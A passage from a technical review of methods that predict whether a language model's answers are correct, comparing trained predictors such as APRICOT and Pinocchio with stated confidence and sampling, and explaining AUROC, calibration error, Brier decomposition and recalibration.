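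Pedapati and colleagues tested this on four question-answering datasets with Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Flan-UL2 and GPT-4. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, which was 0.02 to 0.14 higher than the best untrained method for the same combination. Giving the untrained methods as many responses as the trained one hardly changed the result. With 250 graded answers instead of 1,000, AUROC fell by 0.05 or less in 15 of the 16 combinations.

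The benefit of altering the prompt is less clear. On TriviaQA and CoQA, the most important feature for every model was how much wording the responses to the unaltered prompt shared. Altered prompts mattered more on SQuAD, where the top feature for all four models was how much wording the responses shared after the prompt's sentences were shuffled.

The grading may also have made the task easier. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE score against the reference answer, a measure of shared wording, was above 0.3, and the regression's features also use ROUGE. If a model rambles, its responses will share little wording with each other or with a short reference answer, so the regression could predict the grade without detecting a factual error. On news summaries, which have no single right answer, AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.77.

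The regression transferred well between models. Pedapati and colleagues applied each model's regression to the other three models' answers on the same dataset, for 48 transfers in all. The AUROC was never more than 0.08 below that of the receiving model's own regression. They did not try transferring a regression to a different dataset, which they expected to be harder.

### The record on similar questions

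In August 2026, Mbacke and colleagues tested their classifier, which looks up similar past questions, on three sizes of GPT-4.1. It receives the grades and similarities of the 20 nearest questions, the mean and standard deviation of both sets of numbers, and any available confidence scores. The classifier is either a logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees, whichever has the higher AUROC.

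The table shows AUROCs for the largest GPT-4.1 model. The sampling scores, which include semantic entropy, need 20 extra responses per question. SciQ consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Dataset | Stated confidence | Best sampling score | Stated confidence and similar questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
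| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

Adding the similar questions to stated confidence raised AUROC by an average of 0.015 across all three model sizes, a small gain for almost no extra computation. The full classifier beat the best single score in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.03 on average. Much of this gain probably comes from combining stated confidence with sampling, but Mbacke and colleagues don't report the full classifier without the similar questions, so it is uncertain how much each part contributes. On SimpleQA, the record on similar questions could not replace sampling.

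### Judging the question alone

Some predictors use the question but not the answer. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) pass each question through a small open model and take a vector of its activations. A probe trained on the target model's graded answers then turns this vector into a probability that the target model will answer correctly. Because the activations come from the small model, the method works even if the target model returns only text.

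With vectors from Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Zhu and colleagues compared 15 small models and found that a model's size mattered less than how well its vectors lined up with the target model's pattern of successes. The method was weaker on benchmarks that require a lot of reasoning, and a probe trained on one dataset did poorly on others.

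*Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) applies a similar idea to single facts. If $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the vector that a separate embedding model produces for a fact *f*, the estimate of whether the target model knows the fact is

$$\hat{P}(f) = W^{\top}\mathcal{E}(f),$$

where *W* is a list of weights learned from facts already tested on the target model.

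An AUROC of 0.834 is about as high as the best open-ended averages in Wang and Zhang's comparison, although the models and questions differ. A method can do this well without reading the answer because most test sets contain only one answer to each question, so a predictor can rank answers well just by recognizing hard questions. A question-only predictor is therefore a useful baseline for a predictor that reads the answer, if both are trained on the same data.

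### APRICOT and clustered questions

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, introduced APRICOT, which trains a small language model on the text of both question and answer. Instead of training it to predict whether each answer was correct, they train it to predict how often the target model answers similar questions correctly:

1. The target model answers about 12,000 training questions, and a program grades the answers.
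2. An embedding model converts each question to a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups questions with similar vectors. One group from TriviaQA asks how many fluid ounces there are in an imperial pint, in half a pint and in a quarter of a pint.
3. The share of correct answers in each group becomes the training target for every answer in it. If the target model got two of the three pint questions right, all three answers would have a target of 0.67, including the wrong one.
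4. DeBERTaV3, a language model much smaller than the target model, reads each question and answer and learns to predict the target.

Written out, training minimizes the squared error

$$\Bigl(\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{|C(i)|}\sum_{j \in C(i)} y_j\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted confidence for answer *i*, $C(i)$ is the group that contains its question, and $y_j$ is 1 if answer *j* is correct and 0 otherwise.

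A single grade is weak evidence of how likely the model was to be right, and averaging grades over similar questions gives a steadier estimate. But averaging also blurs the difference between correct and incorrect answers within a group. Most groups have only three questions, so an answer's own grade usually makes up a third of its target.

On TriviaQA, training on group targets gave an AUROC of 0.83 for Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and 0.72 for GPT-3.5. Training on plain grades gave 0.81 and 0.65. On CoQA, both methods gave 0.82 and 0.81, possibly because questions such as "Did she have any children?" look alike but refer to different passages. The target models' own stated percentages did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.63.

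Ulmer and colleagues also trained a version of APRICOT without the target model's answer as input. They report that this version performed respectably and that adding the answer improved performance further. APRICOT therefore learns partly which types of question the target model tends to get wrong.

When Mbacke and colleagues ran APRICOT on the GPT-4.1 models, its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, roughly chance. This looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of the idea. On SciQ, its calibration error was above 0.9 for all three models, which means it gave scores near 0 to answers that were nearly all correct. Even a predictor that had learned only the average accuracy would have avoided such a large error. Mbacke and colleagues used the default settings and acknowledge that tuning would probably help, whereas Ulmer and colleagues had tuned the settings separately for each model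 and dataset. The result shows that APRICOT can't be run on a new task without checking it.

### How Pinocchio works

Pinocchio, which Hayes and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a larger language model and a more varied record. Its input is a short form with the benchmark's name, the target model's name, the question, the answer, and the line "Is the answer correct? (i) No (ii) Yes". Both names are optional, and an image can accompany the question. The program truncates questions to 1,500 characters and answers to 800.

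Hayes and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that accepts text and images. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, in this case less than 1% as many parameters. Training teaches the model to continue the form with "i" for an incorrect answer and "ii" for a correct one. To get a score, the program takes the logits of these two tokens and applies a softmax:

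$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\exp(z_{ii})}{\exp(z_i) + \exp(z_{ii})}.$$

If the logits were 0.5 for "i" and 2.0 for "ii", the score would be 0.82. The logits come from Pinocchio, so the method requires only text from the target model. Scoring one answer takes about a tenth of a second on a single GPU.

To find enough errors, Hayes and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. Of the 20 benchmarks they used, 11 include images, because models still make many mistakes on image questions. When only 1,000 text examples were available for training, adding the image examples raised AUROC on text questions from 0.730 to 0.789.

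The training set has 32,419 graded responses from seven models. Four are highly capable (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) and three are less capable (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). Hayes and colleagues put all responses to the same question in either the training set or the test set. If they had split the responses at random, Pinocchio could have learned the right answer to a test question from another model's graded response to it.

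More data helped more than a larger model. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.861 on text responses, about the same as the 8-billion version. Training on 2,000 responses gave 91% of the AUROC of the full training set. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, this was about 80% of the full set's improvement over guessing.

### Pinocchio's results and its baselines

The main comparison uses 1,953 held-out responses. The last two rows cover only the 1,376 text responses.

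| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 |
| Stated confidence and answer length, combined by logistic regression | 0.649 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 |
| Answer length | 0.566 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, without the reference answer | 0.532 |
| Semantic entropy of a stand-in model's answers | 0.467 |
| Agreement with a stand-in model's answers | 0.466 |

The gap is large, but the baselines are weak. None of them learned from the 32,419 graded responses, and the fitted ones use only one or two numbers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of Pinocchio's advantage comes from its design and how much any predictor would gain from that much training data. It would have helped to compare Pinocchio with a question-only probe trained on the same data, and with a table of each model's past accuracy on each benchmark. The table is relevant because accuracy differs widely between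 benchmarks and Pinocchio's input identifies the benchmark.

Removing the names of the benchmark and the target model lowered Pinocchio's AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the target model's name lowered it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name seems to matter more. Real users' questions don't come with a benchmark name, which makes 0.813 the more realistic figure for most uses.

Pinocchio's predictions depend on the answer. Its AUROC was still 0.805 with the question left blank, and it ranked different models' answers to the same question better than chance. Its predictions don't depend only on hedging, because adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

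Hayes and colleagues got the stated confidence with a single simple request, showing the target model its answer and asking for a number from 0 to 100. Wang and Zhang's results suggest that asking for several candidate answers, or averaging over samples, would have worked better. Hayes and colleagues also seem to have tested stated confidence only on the three less capable models, since their breakdown by model covers only those. On the four stronger models, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.856, but the only baseline they report there is answer length, at 0.595, so it is unknown how well Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 would have judged its own answers to these questions.

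The judge baseline, GPT-5-mini, was also at a disadvantage because it received only the first 800 characters of each answer, which could leave out the conclusion of a long one. Pinocchio had the same limit but had been trained on shortened answers.

### Sampling from the right model

The two lowest figures in the table provide almost no evidence about sampling. Hayes and colleagues drew five answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to avoid paying for repeated calls to commercial models. Semantic entropy therefore measured Qwen's uncertainty about the question, while the answer being scored came from a different and usually stronger model. The agreement score required an exact match between texts, which is unlikely for long answers even when both answers reach the same conclusion.

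Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the methods' assumptions, and ran a second test that sampled the target models directly, using three open models that were not in Pinocchio's training data. For each question from a set of difficult text benchmarks, they drew ten answers. The sampling methods included semantic entropy, self-consistency, the graph measures of Lin and colleagues, and SPUQ, which also varies the prompt.

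| Target model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Best sampling method | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 700 | 0.476 | 0.574 | 0.811 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 1,576 | 0.558 | 0.588 | 0.806 |
| Devstral-2-24B | 1,574 | 0.514 | 0.553 | 0.836 |

Drawing more answers didn't help. For Llama, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 with 10 answers, 0.486 with 20 and 0.477 with 40. On easier questions with short answers, the same program reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, 0.679 on BoolQ and 0.629 on Natural Questions, so something about the hard questions caused the low scores, not simply broken code.

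Hayes and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that the models make the same mistake in every sample. The other is that the NLI model used to group answers was trained on pairs of short sentences and can't determine whether two multi-paragraph solutions agree.

If the cause is that the errors repeat, even careful sampling won't work on such questions. If the cause is the grouping, extracting the final answer from each solution and comparing only those may be enough. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* gives some reason to expect that to work, because it found self-consistency informative on mathematics and other STEM subjects, although it used different models and questions.

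The test is therefore good evidence that Pinocchio beats standard sampling software on long, difficult answers, but weaker evidence that it beats sampling as a method. Pinocchio may also gain from telling the benchmarks apart, because Llama answered 53% of questions correctly on one and 2% on another.

### New models and new subjects

Pinocchio can score answers from models that were not in its training data, in which case the model's name is left out. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 across 13 such models from eight organizations, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 on 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained. This helps anyone who can't collect graded answers from every new model.

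The transfer depends heavily on which models supplied the training data. Hayes and colleagues trained three versions and tested each on the same 11 unseen models:

| Training responses from | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The four highly capable models | 0.649 |
| Those four and GPT-5-mini | 0.778 |
| All seven | 0.814 |

Adding GPT-5-mini increased the data by less than a quarter, so quantity alone can't explain the jump from 0.649 to 0.778. Many of the unseen models are small or old, and their mistakes probably differ from those of Claude Fable 5. A predictor trained only on the answers of a company's best model may therefore not work on a cheaper model.

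Transfer to new benchmarks was better than transfer to unseen models, but most of the new benchmarks closely resembled one in the training data. Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks at a time out of training, and the mean AUROC was 0.875 on those benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. When they excluded MathVision and MathVista, for instance, they still trained on MathVerse, which also consists of mathematics problems with diagrams. When they excluded whole subject areas, AUROC was lower than it had been for unseen models.

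Pinocchio also can't locate an error within an answer. When Hayes and colleagues used it to judge individual steps of a chain of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses a second model to score an agent's proposed actions, without training that second model. An agent is a language model that acts by running code or calling other software. The second model, which is open, reads the same instructions as the agent and the action the agent proposes. The paper computes several scores from the second model's token probabilities.

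One is P(True), with the open model instead of the agent judging whether the action is correct. The other looks at the specific values in the action, *o*, and measures how much more likely the user's request makes them:

$$\log P(o \mid \text{context, request}) - \log P(o \mid \text{context}).$$

Suppose an agent is about to refund $100. If the open model gives "100" a probability of 0.30 with the request and 0.25 without it, the natural log probabilities differ by only 0.18, because 100 is a common amount. If an order number's probability were 0.30 with the request and 0.001 without it, the difference would be 5.7, which suggests that the agent took the number from the request.

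With a large open model as the judge, the first score had an AUROC of 0.825 on 139 hard programming problems, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. With a smaller judge and 2,439 actions from five other datasets, the score's AUROC was on average only 0.022 higher than that of stated confidence, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.043.

Whether the open model's probabilities outperformed self-consistency depended on the agent. Two agents repeated the same action in about 95% of resamples, which left self-consistency little variation to measure. Its AUROCs for them were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the open model's probabilities. For two agents whose actions varied more, self-consistency had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81, and Zhao and colleagues found no clear advantage for the open model's probabilities.

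Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of getting confidence in an action from the smaller judge, Qwen3-32B. Asking it to state its confidence as a number gave an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 lower on five of six datasets than reading the probability of its verdict. Users can still read an open model's log-probabilities when a provider hides those of its own model.

### What the graded record must cover

All of these predictors except Zhao and colleagues' scores need graded answers. Pedapati and colleagues got good results from a few hundred, while APRICOT used about 12,000 and Pinocchio more than 32,000. Pinocchio's users need far fewer of their own because they can start from the released version.

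Training a predictor also requires graded answers. Nearly all the experiments use questions with a reference answer, such as trivia, exam questions and mathematics. A law firm that wants to know which of its memos contain mistakes would have to pay lawyers to grade a sample. If the firm trained only on questions that are easy to grade, the predictor would learn from the cases in which users can most easily check the answer themselves.

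Even a large training set becomes less useful as new questions differ more from the ones in it. Zhu and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between datasets, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that APRICOT may do worse on unfamiliar data. Pinocchio's training data are entirely in English. Methods that ask the target model or compare its answers don't depend on a training set in this way, which is a reason to keep them as a fallback for unfamiliar questions.

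Anyone who adopts a trained predictor therefore needs to test it on graded answers from their own use. A sample of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers would be a reasonable start. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.86 for an AUROC of 0.80 on such a sample. That is precise enough to show whether the predictor works at all on the new task, but choosing between two good predictors would usually require a larger sample.

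## Why a good ranking can come with wrong probabilities

An AUROC measured on a user's own graded answers doesn't show whether an answer with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct. Like the two weather forecasters, a correctness predictor can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse.

Suppose a target model answers 500 mathematics questions with 90% accuracy and 500 history questions with 50% accuracy. A predictor that scores every mathematics answer 0.9 and every history answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The table compares this predictor with one that halves both scores and one that scores every answer 0.7, the average accuracy.

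| Scores for mathematics and history | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.738 | 0 | 0.170 |
| 0.45 and 0.25 | 0.738 | 0.35 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.210 |

Halving a set of calibrated scores leaves AUROC unchanged because the ranking stays the same, but every probability is then half what it should be. Giving every answer the average accuracy as its score brings expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but the scores no longer help to find the errors.

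### Calibration in the comparison of 24 methods

Wang and Zhang measured calibration as well as AUROC, and their results include real cases of both problems. The table shows results for the prompt that asks the model to reason before rating its confidence. The last column is the Brier score of a predictor that assigns every answer the same probability of being correct, the model's average accuracy *p*. This score is *p*(1 − *p*).

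| Target model and questions | Samples | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, TriviaQA | 1 | 89.0% | 0.735 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 26.5% | 0.732 | 0.643 | 0.610 | 0.195 |
| GPT-5-mini, CoQA | 1 | 95.6% | 0.682 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5-mini, CoQA | 5 | 94.6% | 0.727 | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.051 |

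DeepSeek and Qwen have almost the same AUROC, but Qwen's ECE is nearly ten times as high, probably because the two models stated similar confidence while DeepSeek was right 89% of the time and Qwen only 26%. If the scores were too high in every bin, the average confidence is the accuracy plus the ECE, which is about 96% for DeepSeek and 91% for Qwen. Wang and Zhang found that ECE generally fell as models became more accurate, and they suspect that much of this reflects the higher accuracy itself. A low ECE on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence will be calibrated on hard ones.

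For GPT-5-mini, using five samples instead of one raised AUROC by 0.046 but raised ECE from 0.010 to 0.108. The AUROC gain could be noise, since the model made only 22 errors in one case and 27 in the other, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.05 or more. The increase in ECE is much too large to be noise. According to Wang and Zhang, the confidence from a single pass was already close to the true accuracy, and a few inconsistent samples were enough to pull the combined score below it.

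A similar thing happens when random forests average the predictions of their decision trees. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, quotes the usual explanation. When the right score is close to 1, individual predictions can fall far below it but not far above it, so their average ends up too low. If five samples gave confidences of 1, 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.6 for an answer that was almost certainly correct, their average would be 0.91.

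In practice, discrimination and calibration often improve together, and GPT-5-mini on CoQA is an exception. Over all 12 combinations of model and open-ended dataset, taking five samples roughly halved the average ECE of this request, from 0.235 to 0.121. Asking for a verbalized probability distribution (VPD) instead also helped. With Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, it gave an ECE of 0.198 in one pass and 0.079 over five samples, and AUROC rose to 0.797 and 0.840, respectively.

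SteerConf, the method with the highest average AUROC on the open-ended questions, shows how a useful ranking can come from a formula that doesn't produce probabilities. It multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean confidence} \times \text{stability of confidence} \times \text{agreement of answers}.$$

None of the three can be above 1, so the product can't exceed the mean confidence and is usually lower. If all three were 0.8, the score would be 0.51. Lowering the scores can correct an overconfident model, but it makes a well-calibrated model's scores too low. On CoQA, SteerConf's AUROC for GPT-5-mini was 0.776, higher than either figure in the table, but its ECE was 0.440. Wang and Zhang think GPT-5-mini also responded too strongly to the prompt that asks for the most caution.

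On average, VPD with five samples ranked answers practically as well as SteerConf and gave better probabilities. Its average ECE was 0.086, the lowest of any method, compared with 0.162 for SteerConf, and its average Brier score was 0.127, compared with 0.153. VPD is the better choice of the two for a user who wants probabilities and has no graded answers.

Methods that only compare repeated answers produce scores that must be converted before anyone can measure their calibration. Semantic entropy, for example, can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. Wang and Zhang used their tuning questions to fit a function that converts such scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting ECE depends on the conversion as well as the method, and they treat it only as a rough guide. Among the 11 methods, the one with the worst average AUROC (0.756) had the best average ECE (0.120).

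### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A user with some graded answers can *recalibrate* a predictor, which means fitting a function that turns its scores into probabilities. The predictor stays the same. Two common methods need only the scores and the grades.

*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, *A* and *B*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(A s + B)}.$$

It has three steps:

1. Collect graded answers that weren't used to train the predictor. A trained predictor usually does better on its training answers than on new ones, so scikit-learn warns that fitting the curve to those would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1.
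2. Find the values of *A* and *B* that make the observed grades as probable as possible. This is a logistic regression with the score as its only input.
3. Put each new score through the curve.

Suppose the fit gives *A* = −4 and *B* = 3. A stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.69, 0.80 becomes 0.55, and 0.50 becomes 0.27. As long as *A* is negative, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so AUROC doesn't change. Fitting only two parameters takes few graded answers, but the curve can't fix every kind of miscalibration. According to the guide, the method works best when the errors at the high and low ends of the scale are similar.

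*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The seven answers from the earlier AUROC example show how it works. The correct answers had scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the incorrect ones had scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

1. Sort the answers by score and find the share correct at each score. Here the shares are 0 at 0.3, 0 at 0.5, 1 at 0.6, 2/3 at 0.8 and 1 at 0.9.
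2. Wherever the share falls as the score rises, merge the two neighboring groups. The share falls from 1 at 0.6 to 2/3 at 0.8, so these groups become one group of four answers, three of them correct, with a share of 0.75.
3. Repeat until the shares never fall. The final probabilities are 0, 0, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.

Isotonic regression chooses the function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error on the graded answers. It can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but it fits noise more easily than Platt scaling. The guide recommends it for more than about 1,000 graded answers.

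Merging groups creates ties, which can change AUROC. The correct answer with a score of 0.6 was ranked below the incorrect one with 0.8. Both now have 0.75, so the pair counts as half a point instead of zero. The other two correct answers in the group were already tied with the incorrect one, so AUROC rises from 10/12 (0.833) to 10.5/12 (0.875). Merging cannot lower AUROC on the answers used for fitting, because it only joins groups that were in the wrong order. New answers may not have the same reversal. If a new correct answer scored 0.8 and a new incorrect one 0.6, the original scores would rank them correctly, but the recalibrated scores would be tied.

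Hayes and colleagues found that isotonic regression raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.610 to 0.644, but lowered the average AUROC of Pinocchio, their trained predictor, from 0.874 to 0.866 on answers from three models. A user who wants calibrated probabilities and the original ranking can keep both the original and recalibrated scores, and sort by the original.

### Why Pinocchio is more useful than better-calibrated scores

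The table compares Pinocchio with recalibrated versions of stated confidence on the same 1,953 answers. About 53.4% of the answers were correct, which gives the figures in the last row.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
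| Stated confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Average accuracy for every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.249 |

Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence by almost 90% without changing its AUROC. The recalibrated confidence has a much lower ECE than Pinocchio but a worse Brier score. Breaking the Brier scores into parts explains why.

If we group the answers that have the same score, then

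$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(s_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where group *k* has $n_k$ answers, a score of $s_k$ and an accuracy of $\bar y_k$, and $\bar y$ is the accuracy over all *n* answers. This is Murphy's decomposition. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from the true accuracy of each group. *Resolution* measures how much accuracy differs between groups, so a predictor that separates good answers from bad ones has a high resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the target model's accuracy and is the same for every predictor tested on the same answers.

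In the example with mathematics and history, uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. Accuracy in each subject is 0.2 away from the average, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.040. The calibrated predictor has a Brier score of 0 − 0.040 + 0.210 = 0.170. Halving its scores adds a calibration error of 0.133, which raises the Brier score to 0.303. Giving every answer a score of 0.7 puts them all in one group, so calibration error and resolution are both zero and the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.210.

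Platt scaling gives each distinct score its own new value, so the groups stay the same and resolution can't change. So the Brier score of stated confidence fell from 0.326 to 0.232 almost entirely because its calibration error fell. Before recalibration, stated confidence did worse than predicting the average accuracy for every answer. Afterward it did only 0.017 better, so its resolution is probably about 0.02. Pinocchio does 0.085 better than that baseline even with its calibration error included, so its resolution must be at least 0.085.

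The recalibrated confidence is reliable as a probability but doesn't distinguish much between answers. The resolution of calibrated scores is their variance, so a resolution of 0.02 means that they typically differ from the 53% average by only about 14 percentage points. Pinocchio's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones much more clearly but are somewhat wrong as probabilities. Pinocchio is still the better starting point for almost any use, because recalibration can correct its probabilities but can't add missing information to stated confidence.

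The comparison of ECE was also uneven. Hayes and colleagues fitted the recalibrated baselines on half of a set of answers from the same source as the test, while Pinocchio's scores in this table had no such adjustment. In a separate test on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, recalibrating Pinocchio with 100 graded answers per model lowered its average ECE from 0.096 to about 0.064 with either method.

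A lower Brier score can come from better calibration or better discrimination, and scikit-learn warns against using it to judge calibration alone. The score also depends on accuracy, which makes comparisons between datasets misleading. GPT-5-mini's Brier score is much lower on CoQA (0.041) than on Pinocchio (0.164). But the CoQA score is only 2% lower than the score from predicting the dataset's average accuracy for every answer, while the Pinocchio score is 34% lower. Dividing by this baseline score, called the uncertainty term, makes results from different datasets easier to compare.

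### Recalibrating for new models and subjects

Pinocchio's ranking held up well on models outside its training data, but its probabilities did not. Hayes and colleagues recalibrated it for four such models, using 100 graded answers from each and testing on the rest. They repeated this with 25 random choices of the 100 answers.

| Target model | AUROC | ECE, original | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
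|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| granite-4.1-30b | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

These errors are too large for Pinocchio's original output for a new model to be read as a probability. A likely cause is that the new models are wrong more often than the ones Pinocchio learned from. If so, an answer from a new model would be less likely to be correct than an answer with the same score from one of the earlier models, even though higher-scoring answers were still more often correct. Hayes and colleagues don't test this explanation.

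Grading 100 answers is little work for such a large improvement. Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling on all four models, although the usual advice is to use it only with much more data. Platt scaling did better on new subjects. When Hayes and colleagues left whole subject areas out of Pinocchio's training, its ECE on those areas was 0.271. Using about 100 graded answers reduced this to 0.050 with Platt scaling and 0.080 with isotonic regression. Adding the target model's stated confidence to the isotonic version gave 0.065, still higher than Platt scaling alone. With so few graded answers, Platt scaling is probably the safer default because it also preserves the ranking.

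Recalibration didn't restore the AUROC that Pinocchio lost on unfamiliar subjects. Hayes and colleagues suggest that recalibrating is enough if the predictor still ranks a sample of graded answers well, but that it needs further training if its ranking has also become worse.

Pinocchio's ECE varied widely even on familiar material. It was 0.107 in the main comparison, 0.131 on answers from the four most capable models in its training data, and 0.023 on an internal validation set, while AUROC was about 0.86 on all three. On the validation set, Hayes and colleagues tried *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number. The fitted value was 1.34, which turns a score of 0.88 into 0.82, and it lowered ECE from 0.023 to 0.019. A published ECE is therefore a poor guide to how well a predictor will be calibrated on other data, even when its published AUROC is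 a good guide to how well it will rank answers there.

### How balanced training shifts probabilities

Deliberate training choices can also distort probabilities. QueRE uses a logistic regression to score an answer from the target model's replies to follow-up questions. Sam and colleagues *balanced* this regression, giving correct and incorrect answers the same total weight during training, regardless of how many there were of each. They did this because one class was often much larger than the other, with models mostly wrong on hard tasks.

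Suppose the target model is right 90% of the time. The weighting then makes each incorrect answer count nine times as much as a correct one. Take 100 answers that have the same features, 90 of them correct. The ten incorrect answers count as 90, the same as the correct ones, so the regression outputs 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9.

In general, if *q* is the output of a balanced regression and $\bar y$ is the target model's accuracy, the true probability *p* satisfies

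$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

This assumes that the regression fits the data well. When the language model is 90% accurate, an output of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and an output of 0.9 to a probability of almost 0.99. A user who took the outputs as probabilities would distrust many good answers. At 50% accuracy the outputs match the probabilities, and below 50% they are too high.

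The formula keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC does not reveal the problem. A user who knows the target model's accuracy can correct the outputs with the formula. Platt scaling on a sample with the natural mix of correct and incorrect answers would have much the same effect. Training without the weights avoids the problem.

Sam and colleagues report that QueRE is well calibrated, but the evidence is limited. Across Natural Questions, WinoGrande, DHate and BoolQ, its ECE was generally much lower than that of predictors based on the probabilities the target model gives to its possible answers. A predictor can have a lower ECE than these and still give shifted probabilities. In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 answered 87% of BoolQ questions correctly, and at that accuracy a balanced output of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.87 probability of being correct. They also describe balancing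 as part of their general training procedure, so the predictors QueRE was compared with may have had the same shift. A comparison with recalibrated stated confidence, or with QueRE trained without the balancing weights, would have been more informative.

Balancing the training data doesn't seem to improve the ranking. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of balancing on ten medical prediction tasks with data from 605,842 patients: repeating cases from the rarer class, discarding cases from the more common one, and generating artificial cases similar to the rare ones. AUROC fell by 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01, while Brier scores rose by between 0.029 and 0.080.

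These methods change the training data instead of the weights, but repeating rare cases until the classes are equal has nearly the same effect on a logistic regression as giving them more weight. Andersen and colleagues also describe two earlier sets of simulations. In one, balancing made logistic regressions greatly overestimate the probability of the rarer class without improving discrimination. In the other, which covered several kinds of model, standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage. The weighting causes the problem, and it works the same way for language models' answers as for medical records. Anyone who wants probabilities from a correctness predictor should probably train it with the classes as they are.

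### What ECE can miss

A predictor that gives every answer the same score can have an ECE of zero, so a low ECE is meaningful only alongside evidence of good discrimination. ECE can also be low because errors cancel within a bin. Suppose a predictor gives 50 answers a score of 0.61 and another 50 a score of 0.69. In the first group, 35 answers are correct (70%), and in the second, 30 are correct (60%). With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall between 0.6 and 0.7. Their average score and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is 0. With 15 bins, the boundary at 0.667 separates the groups. Each group's score differs from its accuracy by 0.09, so ECE is 0.09. Wang and Zhang use ten bins and Hayes and colleagues use 15, so they could report different ECE values for identical scores.

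Stated confidence causes a related problem because the scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. If nearly all of them fall in one bin, ECE is roughly the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. This may be why GPT-5-mini's single-pass confidence on CoQA had an ECE of only 0.010 even though its AUROC was mediocre.

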